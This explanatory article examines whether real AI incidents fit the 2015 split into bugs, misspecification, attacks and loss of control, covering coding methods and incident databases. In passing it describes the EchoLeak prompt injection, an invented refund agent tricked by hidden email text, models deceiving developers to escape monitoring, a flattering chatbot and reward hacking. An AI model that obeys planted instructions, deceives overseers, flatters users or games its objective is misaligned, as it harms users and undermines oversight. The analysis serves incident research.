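# Do real AI incidents fit the split between bugs, misspecification, attacks and loss of control?

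## What are the four categories, and what would it mean for incidents to fit them?

AI systems in everyday use sometimes do harm. For example, a drafting tool invents a legal precedent and a lawyer files it in court, or a driverless taxi blocks an ambulance. Several public databases now collect such incidents, and people read the records largely to learn what went wrong and how to prevent it from happening again, which requires some way of sorting causes. One of the simplest uses four categories: the system had a bug, its makers specified the wrong thing, somebody attacked it, or people lost control of it. This division comes from a 2015 article about research priorities, and researchers still use most of its vocabulary. It was not designed for sorting incidents, and whether they fit it is an open question.

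### The 2015 article

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) lists work that might help people enjoy the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. It drew on a conference earlier that year and was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Much of the article concerns economics, law and ethics. The four-way split appears in the part on computer science, which pairs four ways an AI system can disappoint its makers with four areas of research and gives a short question for three of those areas.

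| Area | Research problem | Short question | Corresponding failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a system has the formal properties its designers want | "Did I build the system right?" | Bug: the system breaks its stated requirements although the assumptions about its environment hold |
| Validity | Ensuring that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences | "Did I build the right system?" | Misspecification: the requirements or the assumptions about the environment were wrong, so meeting the specification did not give acceptable behaviour |
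| Security | Preventing unauthorized parties from manipulating the system on purpose | (none) | Attack: an unauthorized party intentionally manipulates the system |
| Control | Keeping meaningful human control over a system after it starts running | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Loss of control: people cannot correct, override or stop the system in time once it is operating |

The last column restates each research problem as a failure, which the article itself does not do. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the open letter, does include a question for security in a longer document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*: "How can I prevent unauthorized access?"

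### Assumptions and requirements

The distinction between a bug and a misspecification depends on what it means to prove an AI agent correct. As Russell and colleagues explain, such a proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The proof applies only when φ is true. It also takes ψ as given, so it cannot show that ψ was the right requirement.

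Even an agent proven to satisfy ψ under the assumption φ can therefore go wrong in two ways. First, φ may be false in the real world, and the agent then violates ψ without contradicting the proof. Second, the agent may satisfy ψ but do something nobody wants, either because ψ was a mistake from the start or because φ, which would have made ψ harmless, did not hold.

The article illustrates a mistaken ψ with an example from the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner is instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own dirt container. So it dumps the dirt on the floor, cleans it up, and dumps it again. The code has no errors and nothing about the room is unexpected, but ψ measures how much dirt the robot collects, when the owner wanted a clean floor.

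The same machine can illustrate the remaining cases, though the article does not use it for them. Suppose ψ now requires a clean floor, and φ includes the assumption that anything small and loose is rubbish. Someone drops an earring and the robot swallows it. The floor is clean, as ψ requires, but the owner is worse off because φ was false. Or suppose φ includes a dry floor and someone spills milk. The robot spreads the milk around and violates ψ, but it still meets its specification as a whole, because a conditional is satisfied whenever its "if" part is false. All of these are validity failures. In a verification failure, the room is just as the designers assumed and the robot violates ψ anyway, for example because a sign error in its navigation code makes it skip one wall.

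Russell and colleagues add two warnings about using the distinction. First, no one can verify the specification itself, since "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against. They note that software engineers commonly find that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code. Second, the assumptions in φ are a bigger problem for AI than for older software. An ordinary program has to be correct only for a fixed machine whose workings the programmer knows, while a robot operates in surroundings its designer only partly knows, which leaves much more room for a false assumption.

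The formula has no separate term for an attacker or a human operator. Security failures differ from the rest in who acted and with what intent, and control failures in what people could do once the system was running. Either kind can occur regardless of whether φ or ψ was at fault. The article partly acknowledges this. It closely ties resistance to low-level exploits to freedom from bugs, and says verified systems could make software flaws such as Heartbleed and the Bash bug much rarer. It adds that verification cannot remove every security flaw, because a proof is only as strong as the assumptions behind the specification. On that account, an attacker may get in through a bug or a false φ, and the incident then belongs to another category as well as being an attack.

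### A research agenda that became a vocabulary

The split is not a tested classification of causes, and its authors did not present it as one. They examined no collection of incidents and gave no procedure for assigning a case to a category. They warned that their examples were not exhaustive, and the longer survey, which addresses potential grantees, says that some important topics are surely missing. Asking whether real incidents fit the split therefore holds it to a standard its authors never set. The question is still fair, because the passage that introduces the four areas makes a claim about how systems fail, and because the terms are still used beyond the occasion they were written for.

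*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is the clearest sign of that. It came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and Russell and Tegmark sat on the planning committee. It divides technical safety research into risk assessment, development and control, with separate headings under development for specification and validation, for design, and for verification. Its glossary repeats the two "did I build" questions almost word for word. In the paper, control means monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed.

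These categories do not match the 2015 ones exactly. "Validity" has become "validation" because the newer glossary uses "validity" for how well a test measures what it claims to measure, so a misspecification is also called a "validation failure". "Loss of control" now has a much stronger meaning: an advanced system operates outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. A control failure in the 2015 sense could be as modest as a driver being unable to take back the wheel in time. The document also cautions that different authors define all these terms differently and that its own areas overlap. For example, a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons could belong to development or to control, depending on whether the filter counts as part of the system.

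The update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), keeps these headings and adds a fourth area, societal resilience, on preparing for the failures that prevention misses. Security has no main heading. Defences against adversarial inputs come under design, and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, comes under verification. The update attributes real-world incidents, including cases of psychosis and suicide among chatbot users, to "specification and validation failures". This diagnosis uses the terms of 2015 and assumes that such failures can be distinguished from the other kinds.

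No published study appears to have coded incidents directly into the four categories, so the evidence on whether they fit comes from schemes that resemble this split to varying degrees. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main taxonomies that researchers apply to AI incidents. Some sort incidents by cause and others by the harm done, but none uses these four categories.

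### Incidents, near misses, databases and postmortems

The AI Incident Database defines an AI incident as an event with alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, in which an AI system is implicated. The harm is "alleged" because the database does not judge every factual claim for itself, according to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). A system is "implicated" if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only or main cause, and the label does not mean that anyone has proved a technical defect.

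A near miss, or near harm, is an event in which the system helped to start a series of events that could easily have ended in harm, but something outside the system stopped it. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that counts. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked. For the control category, this means the records will mostly leave out cases where built-in safeguards worked, so nobody can use the records to calculate how often such safeguards fail.

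Other bodies define incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues show that the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and of the European Union's AI Act are based on harm that has occurred. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, even when no one has been harmed. A collection that used California's definition would include control failures that one using the OECD's would leave out, so the proportion of incidents in each of the four categories depends partly on the definition used.

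An incident database is a public collection of such events. Each record in the AI Incident Database describes one event and gathers the source documents about it, so ten news stories about one crash count as one incident. Editors classify a hazard without an event separately, as an "issue". For example, a paper that demonstrates a theoretical attack is an issue until someone carries out the attack and causes harm or comes close to it.

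A postmortem is an account of what caused an incident, written afterwards by the operator or an investigator. News reports can often establish that an AI system contributed to harm. Determining whether φ was false or ψ was wrong also requires knowing what the designers assumed and required, which tends to be recorded in design documents, logs and permission records that outsiders do not see. A good postmortem draws on these and describes the technical and organisational factors together. Even then, φ and ψ may be only an investigator's reconstruction. Formal proofs of safety properties are still neither common nor practical for frontier systems, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, although some developers now publish written specifications of how their models should behave.

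### Four tests of fit

A set of categories may fit incidents well in one sense and badly in another. Four tests cover most of what a user of the categories would want.

Coverage requires that every incident fit a category. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) reproduces Neumann's 1994 classification of computer risks, which has ten entries. Program bugs fit easily under verification, and mistaken requirements under validity. An operator's honest mistake, an equipment breakdown, an act of God and wilful misuse by an authorized user are harder to place. For example, a swindler who makes a deepfake with a tool that works as designed has not manipulated the tool without authorization. Many of these incidents could count as validity failures, on the ground that the designers must have assumed that operators would be careful or that the server room would stay dry.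 Coverage would then be nearly complete, but only because "validity failure" would mean little more than that something unforeseen happened.

Exclusivity requires that each incident fit only one category. Incidents that meet the definition of more than one are straddling incidents. Atherton and McGregor give the example of someone manipulating a support chatbot into handing over control of an account. They class it as a security matter, but the person who gave the chatbot authority over accounts may also have specified the wrong thing, and if staff could not halt the transfers, control failed as well. Their guide describes its headings of misuse, failure and security as "analytical aids rather than mutually exclusive record types". A tie-break rule, such as "if there was an attacker, call it an attack", can always force a single answer, but it discards the information that the incident also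 fit other categories. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether any incident taxonomy can be both exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative.

Agreement requires that coders working separately from the same documents choose the same category for an incident. Researchers measure it with statistics that correct for matches expected by chance. Coders can disagree even if the categories are mutually exclusive, because the public record may not show which one an incident belongs in. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies side by side, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. High agreement would not prove the labels correct, since two coders who read the same misleading news story can make the same mistake.

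The remaining test is usefulness, meaning that an incident's category points to the right fix. For engineers, it is probably the most important test. For example, if the vacuum cleaner's makers label the dumping and re-cleaning a bug, they will search the code for a departure from the specification and find none. If they call it a loss of control, they may add a larger off switch, which the owner will have to stand beside the machine to use. Only the validity label leads them to revise ψ so that it specifies a clean floor instead of a large amount of collected dirt.

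## How can an incident be assigned to one of the four categories?

To classify an incident, a coder needs to know what to look for in its record and what to do when two of the four definitions apply. According to the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), any classification scheme the database adopts should have definitions clear enough to resolve disputes. Russell and colleagues supplied no coding procedure, but a coder can base one on their definitions by turning each into a question.

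### Four questions and the evidence they need

| Question | Answer that gives the label | Evidence needed | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an unauthorized party manipulate the system? | Yes: security failure (attack) | The system's inputs, access records, rules on who may do what | The operator |
| Did the system break a stated requirement while the assumptions about its environment held? | Yes: verification failure (bug) | The written requirement, activity logs, records of changes, conditions at the time | The developer and the operator |
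| Were the requirements or the assumptions wrong? | Yes: validity failure (misspecification) | What the designers intended and assumed, and what people actually needed | The developer for the former, users and the people harmed for the latter |
| Could people have corrected the system in time, and did they? | They could not: control failure (loss of control) | Times of the first warning, of each attempt to intervene and of the harm; the controls that staff had | The operator, sometimes the user |

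Outsiders can sometimes answer the attack question when they can't answer the others. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that could allow an email with hidden instructions to make it reveal confidential data. The public advisories clearly describe the manipulation but not why the model followed the instructions or how Microsoft had designed its filters, so an outsider cannot tell whether a filter failed to meet its specification or the specification never covered such emails.

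Even deciding whether an incident was an attack requires care about who had authority over the system, and database fields can mislead. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) coded 9,001 incidents by type of risk and noticed that the AI Incident Database lists the hackers in one incident as deployers of a Meta system, alongside Meta itself. A coder who took "deployer" to mean a party with authority over the system would miss the attack.

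Deciding whether an incident was a bug depends most on private evidence. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) say that outsiders can nearly always know a system's goals and can often know its methods, but can identify the technical cause of its failure only through expert inference. Someone classifying an incident from a news story can therefore often guess roughly what the requirement was, but not whether the code departed from it. The logs that would settle this may also be gone. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered some customers agreements to store nothing.

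The people harmed by an incident can usually explain why the outcome was unacceptable, so some of the evidence for a misspecification is public. However, their testimony cannot show whether the designers had prohibited that outcome, which anyone classifying the incident must know to tell a misspecification from a bug.

The control question asks both whether staff could have corrected the system and whether they did, because a bad outcome can follow from either failure. If staff had a working stop button, enough warning and enough time but ignored the alarm, the incident is not a control failure under the definition. It would be one if the warning had left them only two seconds to react. Allmendinger and colleagues record what role, if any, a person had between the system's act and the harm. The person might have approved each act, monitored the system with the power to intervene, used it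 as a tool, or had no chance to review or stop it. The person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. These levels describe how an operator arranged supervision, so a coder would still have to find out whether it worked.

Records seldom contain that information. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents, systems that act through tools such as browsers and code editors. In 390 of the records, the sources did not reveal how the system's safeguards had performed. These safeguards include automatic ones, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often human intervention goes unreported. When the sources don't include this information, Kumar and colleagues choose "unknown" and never infer that a safeguard was missing. Allmendinger and colleagues are stricter and require coders to support every label with a quotation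 from the record, or else choose "unknown" or "unclear".

### Why the order matters

If a coder works down the table and stops at the first question that yields a label, no incident in which the system itself behaved unacceptably can be labelled a control failure. Such an incident is a bug if the assumptions φ held and the behaviour violated the requirements ψ, and a misspecification otherwise, so the coder always labels it before reaching the control question.

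A coder will often answer "cannot tell" to the questions about φ and ψ and move on to the next question. The loss-of-control category would then fill up with incidents that were too poorly documented for any earlier label.

Asking about control first produces the opposite problem, because many automated systems act faster than anyone can intervene. A chatbot's false answer reaches the reader as soon as it is produced, and a car can brake wrongly within half a second. A coder would have to call both control failures, along with a large share of the other incidents in the databases.

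Existing schemes tend to start with whether an attacker was involved. Kumar and colleagues reserve the label "safety failure" for events without an adversary. Allmendinger and colleagues apply an ordered list of rules to borderline cases, starting with whether a person deliberately used AI to do harm or the system failed on its own. This is a sensible place to start, since an attack calls for a different response from an accident, and the attacker may try again.

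The order can matter a lot, as an invented incident shows. A ferry company uses an AI agent to read customers' emails and pay refunds for cancelled sailings. The company requires staff to approve any refund over €200, and it has assumed that emails will contain requests from customers and never instructions aimed at the agent.

On Monday, a programmer's update accidentally makes the approval check skip group bookings. On Thursday night, a fraudster with 60 group bookings uses hidden text in an email to tell the agent that all 60 sailings have been cancelled. The agent queues 60 refunds of €900 each. After 15 have gone out, the night manager notices and presses the pause button. This stops the agent from reading more email but doesn't stop the queued payments, and the manager has no other way to stop them. The remaining 45 refunds go out, and the company loses €54,000.

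Each of the four questions would give this incident a different label. It was an attack because the fraudster manipulated the agent without authorization, and a bug because the approval check broke a written requirement that was supposed to hold whatever an email said. It was also a misspecification because the assumption about emails was false, and a loss of control because the manager could not stop the payments in time. The label therefore depends entirely on which question comes first in the codebook.

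### Three tie-break rules

One kind of tie-break rule ranks the categories in a fixed order. Another kind chooses a primary label from the facts of each incident. Researchers have used at least three rules of the second kind, all in schemes with categories other than these four.

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents at a Microsoft service that runs language models into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that executes the models, and operations. When several factors had contributed to an incident, they classified it by the one that appeared first in the incident summary. Under this rule, the ferry company's incident is a bug if its summary starts with Monday's update.

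This rule is weak because it follows the order of the writing, which may differ from the order of events. If the same company issued a press release that opened with "A criminal tricked our booking assistant", the incident would be classified as an attack. The rule probably works within one company whose engineers all write summaries in the same way. For news stories, the category would depend partly on how journalists like to begin.

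*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 1,331 incidents involving children one primary failure, the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm, and does not count contributing failures. By this rule the ferry incident is a loss of control, because the last thing to go wrong was the pause button, and three-quarters of the money left after the manager pressed it. The rule will favour that category whenever somebody tried and failed to stop a system, because people try to stop a system only after something else has gone wrong.

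Closeness is also hard to judge. In one case that Jiao and colleagues work through, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues code the detector's unreliability as the primary failure and the lack of human confirmation before the police response as a contributing one. But the missing confirmation came between the false alarm and the handcuffing, so a coder who went strictly by sequence would have chosen it as the primary failure.

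The third rule is to classify an incident by its consequence. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 50 incidents into six classes and had an outside engineer independently label 20 of them. In two of the incidents, a model made up legal advice or citations, which resulted in legal liability. Both coders classified these by the liability and chose the class for safety and compliance. This rule only describes how two people labeled two incidents. Bajaj had not set it in advance, and in other borderline cases the coders went by the named cause or the primary failure.

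Labelling by consequence is easy in Bajaj's scheme, which defines the safety and compliance class partly by legal risk. The four-way split doesn't refer to consequences, so a coder labelling by consequence would have to ask which category the outcome most resembles. Since the ferry company's money ended up with someone who had no right to it, the natural answer is an attack. Allmendinger and colleagues take the opposite approach to a similar problem. If an attack on an AI system leaks personal data, they code the attack and not the leak.

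So the ferry incident is a bug, a loss of control or an attack, depending on which rule is used. None of the rules selects the false assumption about emails, even though the fraudster would have had nothing to exploit if the agent had never taken instructions from an email.

### What counts as the specification of a learned system?

The ferry company had written down its approval limit, so a coder could find ψ and check the agent's behaviour against it. Language models and other learned systems get much of their behaviour from training, and no single document states everything they should do.

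MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail* describes three kinds of specification that DeepMind researchers distinguish. The ideal specification is what a system's creators want, the design specification is the objective function that training explicitly optimizes, and the revealed specification is how the system actually behaves. A misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design specifications, and a bug is a gap between the design and revealed specifications. But a developer may have written down what it wants too, which gives someone classifying an incident more than one text that could serve as ψ.

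A hypothetical chatbot praises a user's hopeless business plan, and the user then invests and loses a lot of money. The developer had trained the chatbot to produce answers that human raters approved of, and the raters turned out to like praise. The developer had also trained it on conversations in which experts frankly criticized bad plans, and had published a policy that it should not flatter people.

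| Candidate for ψ | Did the chatbot satisfy it? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The training objective: produce answers that raters approve of | Yes | Misspecification |
| The training data: conversations with frank experts | No | Bug |
| The published behaviour policy: do not flatter people | No | Bug |

The event is the same in every row. The result for the training data also depends on what the examples contained. If the chatbot had learned from experts who flattered, it would have followed them faithfully, and the label would change to misspecification. Bajaj uses the objective as the standard when discussing reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring system used to train it. On this view, the model does exactly what the objective specifies, and the fault lies in what the developer chose to measure.

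Ezell and colleagues describe another candidate, the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer supplies with every use. These instructions can be too brief to show whether an agent broke them. In one of their examples, a car dealership's agent has the prompt "you are a car salesman bot", and a user asks it to research something unrelated. If the agent complies, a coder classifying the incident has to decide whether the prompt prohibited other work (a bug) or failed to prohibit it (a misspecification).

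They also observe that an agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. It could therefore be either a system factor or a contextual one in their framework. They advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps to identify a fix. This is good advice for an investigator, but it would undermine a test of the four-way split, because if coders pick labels to suit the fix they have in mind, their labels can't be used to test whether the categories lead people to the right fix.

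It is also unclear whether the requirements apply to the training program or to the trained model. Russell and colleagues distinguish proving that a program correctly implements a learning algorithm from being confident that the resulting agent will meet its design criteria. If a sign error in the training code rewards a model for rudeness, the training program has a bug. But the model has learned what the program rewarded, so someone who classifies the incident by looking only at the model will find a wrong objective.

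Guarantees about learned systems are also usually statistical. Russell and colleagues mention "probably approximately correct" bounds. Roughly, such a bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, training will produce a system whose error rate is at most ε, provided that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. If ψ is a limit on the error rate, one error does not violate it. A weapons detector whose specification allows false alarms on one bag in 10,000 can mistake a bag of chips for a gun and still meet that specification. To call that incident a bug, a coder would need the detector's error rate over many bags, which a record of one event does not contain. The condition that new cases come from the same source is part of φ, and it is seldom exactly true outside a laboratory. A coder who required it to hold exactly could attribute almost any error to a false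 assumption and would hardly ever find a bug.

A codebook can deal with this by ranking the candidates in advance. For example, coders might use the most specific written requirement in force on the day of the incident, then the published policy, and the training objective only if they have neither. They would also record which one they used. This should make their labels more consistent, although it cannot show that the ranking is correct. Researchers could test how much the labels depend on the ranking by coding the same incidents under a different one and counting how many labels change.

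### How to test the split directly

Nobody appears to have published such a study. To conduct one, researchers would first merge database records of the same event, so that widely reported incidents did not have extra chances of selection, and then draw a random sample. Kumar and colleagues, for example, found that 115 of their 602 candidate records were duplicates. With a sample of 300 incidents, the margin of error on any percentage would be at most about six points. The results would describe the databases, which are not a random sample of all AI failures.

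Having coders also classify a separate set of perhaps 100 incidents with detailed postmortems would help explain the results. If they agreed about these incidents but not about the news reports, the main problem would probably be missing evidence. If they disagreed about both, the main problem would more likely be the definitions.

The researchers would then write a codebook. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how language models check the engineering code they write, offers a good template, in which each category has a description, criteria for applying and excluding it, and examples. The codebook would also set the order of candidates for ψ. The researchers would test it on incidents outside the sample and stop revising it before coding the sample, since categories they had adjusted to fit particular incidents would naturally fit those incidents well.

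At least two coders would label every incident without seeing each other's answers. Kumar and colleagues rightly reported no measure of agreement, because their second reviewer could see the existing labels while checking all 487 records. The coders should also be people who did not write the codebook. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a team first settled on a list of 12 ways that interactions between people and agents fail, and two of its members then independently coded 139 incidents. The team was right to settle the list before coding, but the two coders had helped write the definitions and may have shared an understanding that the definitions did not state.

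For each incident, a coder would answer all four questions with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" and quote the passage that supports each answer. The coder would then choose a primary label three times, once under each tie-break rule. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures in AI coding assistants, allowed several labels per incident because many incidents involved more than one kind of failure. Its coders also discussed their disagreements until they were unanimous. A direct test could settle its final labels the same way, as long as the researchers calculated agreement between coders before the discussion.

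Coders would need an "other" option for incidents that are recorded in enough detail but fit none of the categories, and a separate "cannot tell" option for incidents whose records lack the necessary facts. Only "other" would count against the split. A coder who chose it would have to explain what the categories had missed, as the judges do in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*.

The uncertain answers can also be used to calculate the lowest and highest possible share for each of the four categories. Kumar and colleagues calculated such a range for the share of records involving real harm, among those in which they judged that the AI agent had acted. That share was 33%, but in 113 of their records they considered it debatable whether the agent had acted, had been the target, or had only produced output that a person acted on. Reassigning the debatable records in whichever way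 lowered or raised the share most gave a range of 27% to 42%.

Finally, the researchers would publish pass marks before they started. Jiao and colleagues cite a conventional standard for agreement, which uses Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A value above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Researchers should calculate alpha separately for each question, since near-perfect agreement about attacks could otherwise hide confusion between bugs and misspecifications.

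Researchers testing the four categories would have to choose their own thresholds for coverage and exclusivity. They might require that at least 95% of the incidents with enough evidence fit some category, and that at least 90% of those fit only one. To keep "misspecification" from being applied to every unforeseen incident, coders who use that label should have to name the specific requirement or assumption that was wrong and cite evidence that the designers relied on it.

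## What do public databases show when incidents are sorted by cause?

No public database sorts AI incidents into bugs, misspecifications, attacks and losses of control, but several groups have sorted incidents by other sets of causes. Comparing their labels with the four categories gives a rough idea of how many incidents would fit none of them and how many would fit several. These estimates depend heavily on how each database finds its incidents.

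### What each database collects

The AI Incident Database opened in November 2020. People submit news stories and other public documents, and human editors turn them into records. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). By 17 June it had 1,505 incidents. Outside groups can add their own classifications, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of these classifications to every incident. Every breakdown by cause therefore covers only part of the database.

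The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) held 2,249 records on the same day in June. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools. It covers more than the AI Incident Database because it includes public controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI.

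The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software for the work that editors do at the AI Incident Database. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that handles more than 150,000 articles a day groups them into events. Language models then label each article about an AI-related event as describing an incident (actual harm), a hazard (harm that could plausibly follow) or something unrelated, and the event gets the most common label.

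The OECD says in one place that the monitor adds an average of about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it adds 30. Even the lower figure is roughly ten times the rate of the AI Incident Database. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), published in October, counted 279 incidents added to that database since the start of 2025.

The Agent Incident Registry is narrower than the other three. Its 487 records describe events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues included vulnerabilities that researchers had only reported or demonstrated, and left out deepfakes, disputes over training data and audits of bias in models' output. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which is a conflict of interest when the registry is used to measure the share of attacks.

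These databases overlap less than one might expect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* compares 20 incidents from AIAAIC with 16 from the AI Incident Database, all with "agent" in the title. Only six were in both. Anyone using only one database would have missed at least 10 of the 30 distinct incidents.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail, such as journeys driven or questions answered. None of these databases records the number of chances, so a rise in recorded incidents could mean that AI systems fail more often, that people use them more, or that journalists write about them more. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that recorded incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and all three could have contributed.

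News coverage also affects which causes appear. Hoffmann warns that the database overrepresents incidents that attract attention or relate to current debates, and probably underrepresents less spectacular ones. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that over time some take up a growing share, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go. Companies fix many failures that never reach the press. The 156 serious incidents that Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu sorted all came from one Microsoft service, and a public database would probably contain few of them.

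Mixing real harm with demonstrations by researchers distorts the four-way split the most. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) compiled 199 incidents in which an AI agent's action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. An attacker was involved in 109 of them, or 55%. But 89 of the 199 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, and all but one of these involved an attacker. Without these demonstrations, the share involving an attacker falls to 19%. Among the 72 incidents that did harm in the real world, it is 14%.

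The Agent Incident Registry shows the same effect. Kumar and colleagues call 92 of their records "safety failures", meaning no adversary triggered the event.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability or threat disclosed to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
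| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Safety failures make up 19% of all records but 47% of those with real harm. Someone could cite the first figure to argue that AI agents mainly have a security problem, or the second to argue the opposite, but neither figure measures how often agents fail.

A single prolific source can also change the results. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 24% of 336 records in which a generative AI agent had acted. The share rose to 31% when they removed the records from one independent security researcher's website, and to 40% when they removed the ten largest sources.

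Repeated events are also hard to count. A chatbot used by millions of people may invent facts thousands of times, and most of those errors will never get a record. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), editors can file an event as a "variant" of a known incident if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system. Some self-driving car crashes have separate records, while others share one because an investigation grouped them. A single record covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm.

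Automated collection can also count the same incident twice. The OECD's monitor adds new articles to an event for four days, and the OECD says that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. A scandal that returns to the news after a month could therefore have two records. So the share of records with a given cause doesn't measure that cause's share of failures, and it is an even poorer measure of its share of harm.

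The records often lack technical detail too. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that outsiders cannot get from facts that nobody can get, for instance because an operator failed to log a system's inputs or somebody destroyed the logs. Mandatory reporting would help with the first kind but not the second.

Published accounts can also be wrong about the cause. Wang and colleagues compared their initial 253 incident records with the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76, usually to fix a number, a date or the name of a model, and two conflicted with their sources. According to a headline in one of these two cases, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

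### Specification, robustness and assurance

The closest precedent for the four-way split is an early classification by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Two annotators classified each incident separately, and other people reviewed the results. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists how many incidents received each label for "causative factors within AI system". The classification appears to cover 100 incidents, since the counts in several other fields, such as whether anybody died, add up to 100.

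| CSET label | Incidents | Definition | Closest part of the four-way split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 45 | The system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer, operator or others | Misspecification, but also bugs |
| Robustness | 35 | The system operated unsafely because of its environment, changes in that environment, or its inputs | Misspecification through a false assumption, attacks, and some bugs |
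| Assurance | 16 | People could not adequately monitor or control the system while it was running | Loss of control |
| Unknown or unclear | 22 | (none) | Cannot tell |

Assurance is the only label with a fairly close counterpart, loss of control. Assurance is broader, though, because it includes systems that people could not monitor properly but might still have been able to stop.

CSET's definition of "specification" covers both a robot vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt to collect it again and one that skips a wall because of a sign error in its code, since neither does what its designers intended. The name is misleading for readers who think in the terms of 2015, in which the first is a misspecification and the second a bug. Because the definition combines the two, the 45 incidents can't be used to estimate how common either one is.

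"Robustness" failures include both accidents and attacks. A robot vacuum cleaner might spread spilled milk around, or a burglar might stick a printed pattern on the floor to make it drive away from the door. In both cases, the robot behaves badly because of something in its environment. In the four-way split, the milk case is a misspecification, because the designers wrongly assumed the floor would be dry. The burglar's pattern is an attack, and perhaps also a misspecification. If the designers had required the robot to cope with milk and it still failed, the cause would be a bug.

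Another of CSET's fields, the probable level of intent, may not separate attacks from accidents. CSET lists 72 incidents as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected and 24 as unclear. "Deliberate or expected" means that the system behaved more or less as expected by at least one of the people or organisations responsible for it. A successful attack by an outsider could therefore count as an accident, because the operator did not expect the system to behave that way.

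The four counts for causes add up to 118, so some of the 100 incidents must have more than one label. If annotators chose "unknown" only when they chose nothing else, and every incident has at least one label, the 22 unknown incidents leave 78 incidents with 96 labels between them.

Counting one label for each of the 78 incidents leaves 18 extra labels, so between 9 and 18 incidents (12% to 23%) have more than one label. The number is 18 if no incident has more than two labels, and 9 if every incident with extra labels has all three.

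The size of the overlap depends on both assumptions. Annotators might sometimes have chosen "unknown" alongside a named cause to show that there was probably another cause they could not identify. If they did this for 18 incidents, none would need to have two named causes. But if some incidents have no label at all, the labels are spread over fewer incidents and the overlap must be larger.

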